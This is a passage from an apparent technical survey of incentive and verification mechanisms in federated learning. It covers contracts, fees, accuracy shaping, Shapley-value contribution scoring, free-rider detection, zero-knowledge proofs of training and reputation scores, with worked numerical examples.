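With *p* = 1, *d* = 10, *b* = 0.1, *β* = 1 and a cost of 0.0001 per sample, a server with full information buys samples until the next one reduces the error by only as much as it costs. The *n*th sample reduces the error by about 10/*n*², which equals 0.0001 at about 316 samples. The server pays just enough to cover the cost of those samples and makes a profit of 0.837.

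A server without this information can offer a *linear contract*, which pays a fixed share of the measured accuracy. If the share is 0.25, a participant with *n* samples earns 0.25 × 10/*n*² for adding another, so it stops at 158 samples. The table gives rounded figures for this share and for a share of 0.07.

| Terms | Samples | Accuracy | Pay | Participant's profit | Server's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
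| Full information | 316 | 0.868 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.837 |
| Share of 0.25 | 158 | 0.837 | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.628 |
| Share of 0.07 | 84 | 0.780 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.726 |

The figure 0.837 appears twice because the accuracy of the model equals the profit of a server with full information when the share is set by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' formula, 1/(*β*(*p* + 1)<sup>(*p*+1)/*p*</sup>). The server keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. With *p* = 1, it pays out a quarter and keeps 75 per cent. As *p* shrinks towards 0, the share rises towards 1/*e*, or 0.37, so the server always gets at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 per cent, of the full-information profit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that for some tasks no linear contract does better than their formula.

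In this example, a server that knew the participant's cost and the whole learning curve would choose a share of about 0.07 and earn 0.726. A server that sets the share at 0.25 pays 0.193 in rent for work that costs 0.016, but it can set that share knowing only *p* and *β*.

The server doesn't need to know *b*, the lowest reachable error, because *b* lowers the participant's pay by the same amount however many samples the participant collects. If *b* were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the participant would still collect 158 samples, and the server would still get 75 per cent of what a fully informed server could. In the example, this holds until *b* reaches about 0.87, where the pay no longer covers the participant's cost. Above that, the server would have to raise the share, and it would need to know *b* and the cost per sample to work out by how much.

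### Why one test point is enough

Suppose the server owns a single test example. It pays 0.25 if the model classifies the example correctly and nothing if it doesn't. The expected payment is 0.25 times the model's accuracy, as it would be with a million test examples. A participant that cares only about its average profit therefore collects the same 158 samples. If it collected 50, its chance of being paid would fall from 84 to 70 per cent, which would reduce its expected payment by 0.034 and its data collection costs by only 0.011.

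The server can learn almost nothing from one test point about whether a particular participant did the work. The contract still succeeds because skipping the work makes payment less likely, and the participant loses more in expected pay than they save.

A larger test set allows more refined contracts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that noise in the test stops mattering once the number of test examples is on the order of log *d*, while training a good model takes a number proportional to *d*. With a test set between these sizes, a server with a prior over *b* can offer a menu of accuracy targets and payments. As in the two-item menu for hidden costs, one type of participant earns a rent (here the one that knows the task is easy), and the server asks the other type for less data than it would like. With a very large test set, the server doesn't need the participant, because it can train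 on the test data.

### What the linear contract takes for granted

The test has to be right on average for the data the server cares about, and the participant must not see the test examples before it hands over the model. The participant also has to be *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares about the average payment and not how much the payment varies. A phone owner with a few cents at stake may well be risk-neutral, but a hospital that spends months labelling data would be unlikely to accept a 16 per cent chance of getting nothing because of one unlucky example.

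The server must also know how fast the model's error falls as it trains on more data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues take this error curve from theoretical bounds that often overstate the true error. They explain that if the curve overstates the error, the server still gets a model at least as good as planned but overpays, and a participant that discovers the true curve while working may change its plans.

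In one model, the quality of labels is less of a problem than the quantity of data. If careful labelling costs more, the participant picks the cheapest combination of care and quantity that reaches its target accuracy. The level of care in this model doesn't depend on the contract, so the server can work it out in advance.

In federated learning, the participant starts from the server's current model. If that model already scores 0.80, sending it back unchanged earns 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for no work, which is more than the 0.193 from collecting 158 samples. The server could pay only for improvement, but the model barely improves late in training, so honest work would then earn little too.

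The contract also assumes a single participant. Suppose the server divides the same 25 per cent among ten and measures the accuracy of the model they train together. Each gets 2.5 per cent, so a sample is worth a tenth as much to whoever collects it, and all ten stop once the group has 50 samples. Accuracy falls from 0.837 to 0.70, and the server's profit falls from 0.628 to 0.525. The server can avoid this by testing each participant's model separately, if it can see those models.

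Repeated contracts have a further drawback when the participant has to learn from its payments what kind of data the server wants. Over *T* rounds, the server's accumulated shortfall grows in proportion to *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, compared with *T*<sup>2/3</sup> if the server collected the data itself. With sixteen times as many rounds, the shortfall is 8 times as large instead of 6.3 times.

### A registration fee and a pass mark

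Tian and colleagues' scheme deals with hidden data quality and hidden effort together. Each contract on the menu has a registration fee *f*, a reward *R* and a pass mark. A participant pays the fee before training. If its model misses the pass mark, the participant gets no reward and loses the fee.

The chance of passing is quality *θ* times effort *e*. With *c* as the constant in the cost of effort, the participant's expected profit is

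*θeR* − *f* − ½*ce*²,

which is largest when *e* = *θR*/*c*. A higher reward draws out more effort, especially from participants with good data. The fee has no influence on effort, because the equation deducts it whether or not the participant passes. (In the text, the fee is a penalty for those who fail, which suggests that those who pass get it back. Passing would then be worth *R* + *f*, and effort would be higher.)

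Tian and colleagues conclude that the reward for every type should be the full value of a passing model to the server. As in a franchise, the participant keeps everything its effort produces, so it has no reason to slack, and the server earns its money from the fee. If all participants had the same known quality, this would be the best the server could do, and hidden effort would cost it nothing.

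With two types, the conclusion holds only for the better one. Suppose that half of the participants have a quality of 0.4 and half a quality of 0.8, that a passing model is worth 1, and that *c* is 1. If both rewards are 1, both fees must be the same, because otherwise everyone would take the cheaper item. The weaker type would pay at most 0.08, so the server earns 0.08 from each participant. If the server cuts the weaker type's reward to 0.25, the better type finds that item less attractive, and the server can charge the better type 0.305.

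| | Weaker type: reward | Weaker type: fee | Better type: reward | Better type: fee | Server's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward for both | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best menu | 0.25 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.17 |
| Server knows each type | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The printed solution leaves out the effect that one type's reward has on the fees of all the types above it. The same effect is why the small item in the two-cost menu shrinks. The ten types in Tian and colleagues' experiment have similar quality scores, so the correction is modest. The lowest type's reward should be about 10 per cent below the full value.

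The low pass marks are a bigger worry. Models that scored 93 per cent locally scored only 46 per cent on the server's test, so Tian and colleagues set marks in their digit experiment from 23 per cent for the lowest type to 41 per cent for the highest. Guessing among ten digits gives 10 per cent, so these marks can stop a participant that sends in noise. They are much less useful against one that does part of the training, since its model may pass 23 per cent early on. The assumption that halving effort halves the chance of passing is doubtful at such marks. Once the server's own model scores above 41 per cent, a participant could also pass by sending it back, although Tian and colleagues propose raising the marks slightly in each round.

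In the experiment, the contract produced more accurate models than equal pay for everyone. But the simulated participants worked at the levels the formula predicts, from 0.279 for the lowest type to 0.936 for the highest, while those on equal pay all worked at the average level. The result shows that a model improves when the owners of broad data work harder, but it is not evidence that a fee and a reward would make them do so.

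Paying everyone who reaches a pass mark also gives a participant that barely passes as much as an excellent one. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) tested this with 30 participants, of whom two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one resubmitted old updates. Late in training, the noise regularly passed a fixed mark, and the participants that sent it earned as much as honest ones. The noise senders earned less under a scheme that paid according to each update's score.

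### Would phone owners pay a deposit?

A deposit lets the server deter cheating with a weaker test. Suppose low-cost participants in the two-cost example deposit 17.78, the same amount as their pay, and lose both sums if the server catches them cheating. The required detection rate then falls from 90 to 45 per cent.

Honest participants can also lose their deposits, because phones sometimes drop out of a round. If an honest participant has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out just before it uploads, its expected loss is 0.05 × 35.56 = 1.78, which is its entire profit.

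Tian and colleagues' fees are even harder to accept. By their formulas, a participant of the lowest type passes only 0.790 × 0.279 = 22 per cent of the time. For each unit of money it pays as a fee, it spends another on training, for a 22 per cent chance of winning about nine units. It breaks even on average, which is enough for a simulated participant, but a phone owner would probably decline.

Participants would also have to trust the server. The server already has the model when it announces the test result, and it can keep the reward by declaring a failure. Nguyen and colleagues mention disputes over late or withheld payments as one reason for using blockchain contracts. Such a contract can release money automatically, but somebody still has to supply the test result.

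The server could hold back a participant's first earnings as a deposit instead of asking for money up front. That works for hospitals and banks, which stay for many rounds and can sue if the server cheats them. A phone may take part only once, so it might never build up a deposit.

### When the reward is the model itself

Organisations often join because they want the trained model, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, by Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, calculates the extent of this free-riding.

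In one version of their model, *m* samples give an accuracy of *a* − 2√(*k*/*m*), where *a* is the best reachable accuracy and *k* measures how hard the task is. A participant's benefit is the accuracy minus the cost of its own samples. If *a* is 0.95, *k* is 1 and each sample costs 0.001, a participant on its own collects 100 samples, reaches an accuracy of 0.75 and has a benefit of 0.65.

Suppose ten such participants pool their data. If each still collected 100 samples, the shared model would reach an accuracy of 0.887. But the thousandth sample adds only 0.00003 to the accuracy and costs its collector 0.001, so participants cut back until the whole group has 100 samples. The shared model is then no better than one participant's would have been. If costs differ, only the participant with the lowest cost collects anything. If the cost is too high for any participant alone, nobody collects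 any data.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose *accuracy shaping*, in which the server gives each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much that participant contributed:

1. For up to 100 samples, the participant gets a model no better than it could have trained itself.
2. For each sample after that, the accuracy rises by slightly more than the sample costs, so it pays to continue.
3. When this rising line reaches the accuracy of the full shared model, the participant receives that model.

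In the example, each participant now collects about 261 samples, and everyone receives the group's model, which reaches 0.911. The threat of a degraded model is enough to make participants collect the data, so the server never has to hand one out.

Participants gain nothing from this improvement, since the server asks for so much data that they are only as well off as they would be alone. Karimireddy and colleagues intend this, because they want as much data as possible for the model's users. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, aim to benefit the participants instead. In their scheme, each pair of participants swaps samples one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. A participant in a group of ten who collects one more sample can then receive nine in return, if the others have collected as many.

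| Rule for ten equal participants | Samples each collects | Samples behind each model | Accuracy | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100 | 100 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| Same model for everyone | 10 on average | 100 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Accuracy shaping | 261 | 2,608 | 0.911 | 0.650 |
| One-for-one exchange | 46 | 464 | 0.857 | 0.811 |

The last row is the best of several stable outcomes. If all participants collect the same number of samples, any number between 10 and 46 is stable, because nobody gains by collecting more than the others will match. Hakim and colleagues therefore have participants report their costs and benefits, and compute the best stable outcome from the reports. Reporting truthfully is in each participant's interest only if the organiser enforces the result, for example by giving no data to anyone who brings less than the recommended amount. Without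 enforcement, a participant can understate how much it is willing to collect, so that the organiser asks more of the others, and then bring more than it announced. Participants also exchange raw data in this scheme, so it doesn't carry over directly to federated learning.

Accuracy shaping also has demanding requirements. The server has to know or verify each participant's cost, although an extension allows for hidden costs by giving participants an information rent. The server also has to count genuine samples, and those samples must be equally valuable. Finally, it must be able to withhold the good model, but in ordinary federated learning it sends the current model to every participant it picks before any of them has done the work.

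### Participants who lie, or whose data differ

*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) adds protection against false cost reports. Participants promise to use as much data as they would if they trained alone, and pay a penalty if they use any other amount. Participants with higher costs would use less data alone, so participants would be tempted to exaggerate their costs. To prevent this, each participant pays a fee before training that takes away its gain from the collaboration. After training, the server forms random groups of three. The member whose reported cost lies between the other two receives three times the average gain of the other participants, and the other two end up as well off as if they had trained alone.

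A participant does best to report its true cost if it believes that this cost is as likely to be above anyone else's as below it. A participant that knows more can do better by lying. For example, one that knows its cost is higher than 90 per cent of the others' has an 18 per cent chance of landing in the middle if it is honest, and a 50 per cent chance if it claims a typical cost. Honest participants did best in the experiments, but Bornstein and colleagues drew the rivals' costs from a bell curve centred on each participant's own, so the belief that the proof requires was true by design. They also assume that the server knows how much data each participant used.

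Free-riding does more damage when participants' data come from different distributions. Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which 98 per cent of Alice's cases are of kind A, 98 per cent of Bob's are of kind B, and both need a model that is right about both kinds. If each contributes one sample, there is a 96 per cent chance that the two samples cover both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to keep sampling until she meets a case of kind B, which takes about 150 samples for 95 per cent confidence. This outcome is stable because Bob has what he needs and Alice can't manage with fewer samples. In other examples, even the best stable outcome requires far more samples than cooperation, and the ratio between them has no upper limit.

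One remedy is to divide the work so that its total cost is low, then pay each participant exactly what its samples cost. Participants then have no reason to misreport their data, because the payment covers their assigned share. However, the money has to come from outside the group, and the scheme depends on participants supplying the samples they are paid for.

Participants can also fund the payments themselves. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two rules under which all payments add up to zero. One gives each participant its *Shapley value*, the average amount it adds over all the orders in which participants could have joined the group. The other, the *externality rule*, reimburses each participant's costs and taxes it on what it gains from the group's data.

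The Shapley rule leads participants to contribute too much. In an example with three identical participants, accuracy is 1 − 1/(*S* + 1) for a total contribution of *S*, and each unit costs 0.03. Without payments they contribute 4.8 units in total, and the best total for the group is 9. Under the Shapley rule they contribute 17.7, because the rule also credits them for what they would have added to a group of one or two, where data are scarcer and worth more. Their average benefit after costs is 0.770, less than the 0.779 they get without payments.

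The externality rule reaches the best total, with a benefit of 0.81 each. When participants' data differ, Alkarmi and colleagues find that the Shapley rule can leave some worse off than training alone, while the externality rule doesn't as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. However, the externality rule doesn't match each participant's benefit to its contribution. It is also complicated to run, because every participant has to propose a contribution and a price for every other participant, and each one's data must be useful to at least three participants. Both rules base payments on each participant's contribution, so a participant that could overstate its contribution would collect money for work it skipped.

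*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) has the server pay participants according to a scoring function instead of tying their reward to the shared model. A participant's income therefore no longer rises automatically when others improve the model. This removes the reason to free-ride, provided that a participant can't earn a good score without doing its own work.

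## Can the server check the work without seeing the data?

Contracts, auctions and reputation systems all need some signal of what a participant did, either to confirm that it delivered on its contract or bid, or to calculate its reputation score.

### Counting samples

The easiest signal to collect is the number of samples a participant reports, which also sets its weight in the average. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how a false report affects the model in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. Ten of 100 simulated participants trained in each round, and one participant always reported three times its real number of samples. In a group of ten with equal data, this raises its weight from 10 to 25 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy fell by 2.58 to 3.79 per cent, depending on the training algorithm.

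Wu and colleagues propose using a participant's update to estimate how many samples it really trained on. One pass over 1,600 samples in batches of 50 takes 32 steps, and each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times a gradient. Dividing the total movement by the average step size gives roughly the number of steps, which gives the number of samples. A small extra network on the participant's device learns a correction factor, which the server compares with values from its own training runs. In the experiments, this method restored accuracy almost to its level under honest reporting and added less than 10 per cent to participants' computing.

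However, participants calculate the correction factor and the average gradient themselves, so one that lies about its sample count could lie about these too. The estimate also counts training steps rather than distinct samples. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), a simulated free-rider copies a few samples until it holds as many as the average participant, so no method that depends only on quantity can detect it.

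### Testing an update

A server can measure the quality of updates directly if it has a validation set, its own data for testing them. The simplest measure is *leave-one-out*, the accuracy of the combined model minus its accuracy without one participant's update.

Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, give an example with three participants. The untrained model has an accuracy of 0.10. Training on data from participant 1, 2 or 3 alone raises it to 0.50, 0.70 or 0.60, respectively. Training on data from participants 1 and 2 gives 0.80, either other pair gives 0.90, and all three give 0.96. Leave-one-out scores each participant by how much accuracy falls without their data, which gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.16. These scores total 0.28, while the group gained 0.86, because each participant's data can partly replace the others'. Two participants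 with identical data would both score zero.

The Shapley value, which averages over all joining orders, avoids this:

| Participant | Adds if first | Adds if second (average) | Adds if last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Participant 1 adds 0.10 if it joins after participant 2 and 0.30 if it joins after participant 3, which gives the 0.20 in the second column. The "last" column is the leave-one-out score. In general, with *n* participants and *v*(*S*) for the accuracy of a model trained by group *S*, the Shapley value of participant *i* is the sum, over all groups *S* without *i*, of

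[*v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / [*n* × *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|)],

where *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such groups of the same size. The scores always add up to the group's total gain, and a participant that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible group. That makes seven for three hospitals, 1,023 for ten participants and more than a million for twenty, which at an hour each would take 120 years. (*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* puts the number for ten participants at 3,628,800, but that is the number of joining orders, and different orders share the same groups.)

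*GTG-Shapley* (2021) avoids retraining by assembling each group's model from updates that participants have already sent, and skips calculations that would change little. Wei and colleagues object that models assembled this way have no guarantee of accuracy, so they train real models, but only for the few groups that most affect the result. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) says good approximations need about *n* log² *n* evaluations, and *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) still considers sampling methods computationally demanding at the scale of federated learning.

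The scores also depend on how the server combines updates, as Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. Krum, a defence against corrupt updates, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so leaving out almost any other participant changes nothing. Pejo and colleagues also built two attacks that worked across a range of settings. In one, a participant shapes its update to raise its own score, and in the other, to lower a rival's. Competing companies that share a reward have a reason to lower each other's scores.

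### How large a validation set?

Suppose one participant's update corrects 2.5 per cent of the model's answers and spoils 1.5 per cent, a net gain of one percentage point. On 1,000 test examples, chance typically moves the measured gain by about 0.6 points, and in roughly 6 per cent of cases the server would measure a loss. With 10,000 examples the typical error falls to 0.2 points. But that is six times as many examples as a low-cost participant trains on in the two-cost example, and a server that owned them could train a reasonably good model alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that testing needs fewer examples than training, so a server with some intermediate amount of data can check work that it could not do itself.

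The examples must also resemble the data the model will be used on. *CoAst* (2024) says it is infeasible to obtain a validation set that covers all participants' data, since a server with one would already know what data they hold.

### Honest participants with unusual data

These tests are unfair to participants whose data differ from everyone else's. Suppose the server tests updates on 1,000 patients, of whom 980 have common conditions and 20 have a rare disease. The current model is right about 882 of the common cases and none of the rare ones, so its accuracy is 88.2 per cent. With an ordinary hospital's update, it gets 892 common cases right and still no rare ones, and accuracy rises to 89.2 per cent. With a specialist clinic's update, it gets 14 rare cases right but only 832 common ones, and accuracy falls to 84.6 per cent. The clinic's update therefore appears to damage the model.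 But if the server averaged it with nine others, the loss on common cases would probably be small, and no other participant can teach the model to recognise the disease.

In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call such participants *Mavericks* and prove that Shapley values underrate them. Early in training, a Maverick scores lower than an ordinary participant because its update points away from where the model is heading. Later its score rises to about the same level as the others', even if it holds much more data. The proof assumes that the test data closely match the real distribution, so a better validation set would not solve the problem.

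Huang and colleagues instead select participants by comparing each one's mix of classes with the overall mix, and bring in Mavericks when the model has most to gain from the rare classes. Models converged at least 26.9 per cent faster than with other selection methods under federated averaging, and at least 11.3 per cent faster under a variant in which participants send single gradients. But the server has to know each participant's mix of classes, which is a hidden type.

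Some servers compare updates with one another instead of using a validation set. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between a participant's update and the average update. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose ten participants send updates of equal length, nine in the same direction and one, from a specialist, at right angles to the rest. Each of the nine has a similarity of 0.99 with the average, and the specialist has 0.11. A free-rider that guessed the common direction from earlier rounds would also get 0.99.

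In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) compared cosine similarity with Shapley values on four image datasets, three of them medical. With nine participants, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings. Cosine similarity was therefore almost useless for identifying who had contributed most.

### Updates that only look trained

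Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study participants that have no data and make up updates to collect the reward. They proposed a detector that looks for statistical anomalies in the submitted parameters. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proved that free-riding can succeed even if the participant just returns the model it received. If one participant in ten does this, the average moves nine tenths as far as it otherwise would. Training still converges, only somewhat more slowly, so the server has no sign of a fault. Defences that search for outliers miss the free-rider because its update is the shared model itself.

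Later in training, leave-one-out scores don't help much either. An honest participant then changes the model very little, and so does an idle one.

*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) deals with organisations that train in early rounds and later free-ride, sometimes only intermittently. The server simulates known kinds of free-riding and looks for participants whose updates resemble the simulations, so a participant with a new method could escape detection. The method needs no validation set, but the server has to see every update, and the study assumes that only one kind of attack occurs at a time.

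*Data-Free Contribution Estimation* describes a method that also works without a validation set. It scores each update by its entropy, a measure of how varied the update is, and flags participants whose scores are outliers. In tests with one free-rider among five participants, detection was weaker early in training, and the method sometimes flagged an honest participant. Outliers are hard to define in small groups. With five participants, no score can be more than two standard deviations from the average, so the common cutoff of three would never flag anyone.

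### What privacy hides from the server

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the model before and after the round, so it cannot test, compare or leave out individual updates. A participant can calculate its own leave-one-out score by subtracting its update from the new model or adding it to the old one, but the server has to trust the participant to report the score correctly.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that are compatible with secure aggregation, though participants still score themselves. *Fair-Private* averages what a participant adds when it joins first and when it joins last, then scales the results so that they sum to the group's total. With the figures from Wei and colleagues' example, this gives 0.22, 0.32 and 0.32, the same as the Shapley values.

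*Everybody-Else* scores each participant using only the reports of the others. Each of those other participants measures how good the model is without its own update, and how much the rest of the group adds to what it could do alone. In the same example the scores are 0.27, 0.30 and 0.30, closer to equal shares. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a participant that adds nothing can still get a positive score, which is a quarter of the total in their example with three participants.

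In larger groups, this matters more. If contributions simply add up, the formula gives a participant that is responsible for a share *a* of the gain

(*n* − 2 + *a*) / (*n* − 1)²

of the total. Among nine participants, a free-rider would get 10.9 per cent, and one responsible for half the gain would get 11.7 per cent. The ranking is still informative. In the experiments with nine participants, it had a correlation of between 0.89 and 0.95 with the Shapley ranking. To pay by these scores, the server would first have to stretch the differences, for example by subtracting the lowest score from all of them, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues do for their comparisons. The lowest-ranked participant would then get nothing, however good its work.

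Both scores also require every participant to hold the same representative test set. A participant could train on it before the next round, but Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that everyone trains honestly. They mention a compromise, FedGT, in which the server sees the summed updates of smaller groups and looks for bad ones. This hides each participant's update among fewer others.

#### Noise

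Differential privacy limits checking even if the server sees every update. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, each participant limits its update to length *L* and adds noise with a standard deviation of *σL* to every parameter. Suppose that *σ* is 1 and, generously, that the server knows the exact direction in which an honest update should point. Measured along that direction, an honest update exceeds pure noise by at most *L* on average, which is one standard deviation. If the server accepts updates that measure more than *L*/2, at most 69 per cent of honest updates pass, along with 31 per cent of updates that are only noise.

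The pay times the difference between these two rates (0.38) must cover the cost of honest work, which is 16 for the large item in the two-cost example. The server would therefore have to pay 42 for training that is worth 32 to it. Over 100 rounds, the lead grows a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold, so the server could easily recognize honest work, but only from participants that keep coming back.

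Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025) also warn in *CoSIFL* that heavy noise distorts the signals that rewards depend on. Their scheme pays participants partly for data and partly for accurate alarms, which participants raise if the shared model does badly on their private test data. Xu and colleagues' server also can't react to a participant's bad test result by choosing that participant less often, because it fixes its selection probabilities before training starts.

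Participants may also choose their noise strategically. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) discourages this by paying them in tokens for adding less noise. Participants need tokens to buy the updated model. The tokens expire after a set number of rounds, and nobody may train from a model more than that many rounds old. The server doesn't need to know what privacy is worth to anyone. Pagoti and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

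The server credits tokens according to the noise level each participant declares. Pagoti and colleagues think that participants won't lie, because there is no money at stake and extra noise would lower the accuracy of the model they want. But their analysis assumes that the model's value does not change when one participant reduces its noise. Under that assumption, a participant that promises to reduce its noise but doesn't still collects the tokens and loses nothing.

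### Proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic certificate that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing about the computation's private inputs. In principle, a participant could prove that it ran the agreed training program on data that the server never sees. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving one pass over 1,600 samples in 32 steps would take almost eight hours. The server could check each step's proof in 0.13 seconds.

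Other systems are faster. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one, zkDL, that takes tens of seconds for a network of about the same size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a method that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step for language models, because it adjusts and proves only a small set of parameters. The method needs 24 to 38 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for phones.

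#### Proving a score

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well its model performs rather than how it was trained. The trainer first commits to the model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its exact parameters. Only then does the auditor reveal the test data, so the trainer can't tailor the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model does on the test. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs.

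In federated learning, such a proof could let the server test an update that secure aggregation hides. But committing to the model takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. A company that publishes a finished model commits to it once, while a participant would need a new commitment every round because its model changes. The server would also need new test data each round, because participants have seen the old data.

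Participants can also prove how well a model performs on their own data. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), they prove that the shared model's error on their data is below a threshold, without revealing the error. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a participant proves its model's performance before handing it over, so the server can't take a good model and then deny its quality. This protects participants, but the server learns little from the proof if their data are narrow, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment, where a model did far better locally than on the server's test.

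In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server also proves that it calculated cosine similarities correctly and excluded only updates below the threshold. A specialist clinic could then be sure that the server had followed its rule, though the rule might still exclude the clinic's update.

#### Spot checks

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, check only a random sample of training steps:

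1. Each participant pays a deposit and commits to its data and, after each step, to the resulting update.
2. The system then picks steps at random to audit.
3. For these steps, the participant splits its data into encrypted pieces among several verifiers, who repeat the calculation together without any of them seeing the data.
4. If the result differs too much from the committed update, the participant loses its deposit.

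The verifiers' arithmetic differs slightly from that of a graphics processor, so Su and colleagues run trial steps in advance to measure how much honest results differ and set the check's limits. Limits based on only 20 trial steps were so tight that the check rejected 32.4 per cent of honest steps on longer texts, but with 100 trial steps it rejected none. They tested the check on a small image network and on language models with 110 million and 600 million parameters, training only the last two layers of the language models. In each case they falsified a fifth of 2,000 steps, for instance by resubmitting an old update. No attack succeeded when the verifiers audited every step.

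Su and colleagues estimate how long checking takes for five participants, 1,000 rounds and a network with 61,700 parameters. Repeating every step takes 1,920 seconds, auditing 1 per cent of the steps takes 19.5 seconds, and a zero-knowledge method takes about 12,190 seconds. The figures come from different machines and leave out communication.

| Method | What it establishes | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
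| Kaizen, as Liang and colleagues report it | Training steps followed the program | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning steps followed the program | Language model, few parameters trained | 17–31 s per step |
| Su and colleagues | Sampled steps followed the program | 61,700 parameters | About 0.4 s per audited step |
| Liang and colleagues | The model reaches a certain score | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s per test, plus commitment |

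A low audit rate requires a larger deposit. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, a participant that skips 100 of 1,000 training rounds faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is audited. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of 1.76 times the cost of those 100 rounds is enough to deter it, compared with 1.11 times at an audit rate of 10 per cent. But a participant that skips all 1,000 rounds saves ten times as much, so losing the larger deposit would not deter it. The server also has to expel it or stop paying it after the first failed audit, which at a rate of 1 per cent comes after 100 rounds on average.

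Su and colleagues state that their method doesn't check the quality of the data. A participant can commit to mislabelled samples, train on them exactly as instructed and pass every audit.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area in which a program can run without interference from the device's owner. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program, and the program can add how long it ran. This *attestation* avoids the computation that a cryptographic proof requires, but the server has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and participants whose devices lack the feature can't join. *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework for making federated learning comply with policies, cites several systems that use attestation.

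Attested training time would fill a gap in Kang and colleagues' contracts, which depend on a clock speed that the server can't observe. But it would not show what data the participant trained on. A participant that runs the approved program on a few samples, copied many times, still gets a valid certificate for all of that time.

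## Can a participant's track record replace knowledge of its quality?

Each check described so far covers one piece of work and is sometimes wrong. A reputation score combines the results of many checks, so a single error matters less. Servers can use the score in two ways.

One use of a track record is *screening*. If a participant's quality is stable, its past results predict its future ones, and the server can choose participants by their records without knowing what makes their updates good. This works even when data quality is unrelated to cost, in which case a menu of contracts cannot separate better participants from worse ones. Suppose half of the participants pass the server's test 80 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent. If the server decides after one test, it drops 20 per cent of the better participants and keeps 40 per cent of the worse ones. If it waits for ten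 tests and keeps everyone with at least six passes, those errors fall to 3 and 17 per cent. Waiting for ten results is practical with a hospital that trains repeatedly, but not with a phone that trains once.

The other use of a track record is *discipline*. A bad record costs a participant future income, which gives it a reason to do the work now. This works only if participants expect to return under the same name and would earn enough by returning to care about losing that income. The experiments in this section test only screening, because their simulated participants do not change their behaviour in response to pay.

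### Belief, distrust and uncertainty

The group that designed the menu of clock speeds also proposed an influential reputation score. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, build it with *subjective logic*, a method of reasoning that leaves room for not knowing. The server counts the training iterations in which a participant did well (*α*) and badly (*β*). Its opinion of the participant has three parts that add up to 1:

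- uncertainty *u*, the share of data packets that the wireless link loses;
- belief *b* = (1 − *u*) × *α*/(*α* + *β*);
- distrust *d* = (1 − *u*) × *β*/(*α* + *β*).

The score is *b* + *γu*, where the constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how far uncertainty counts in the participant's favour.

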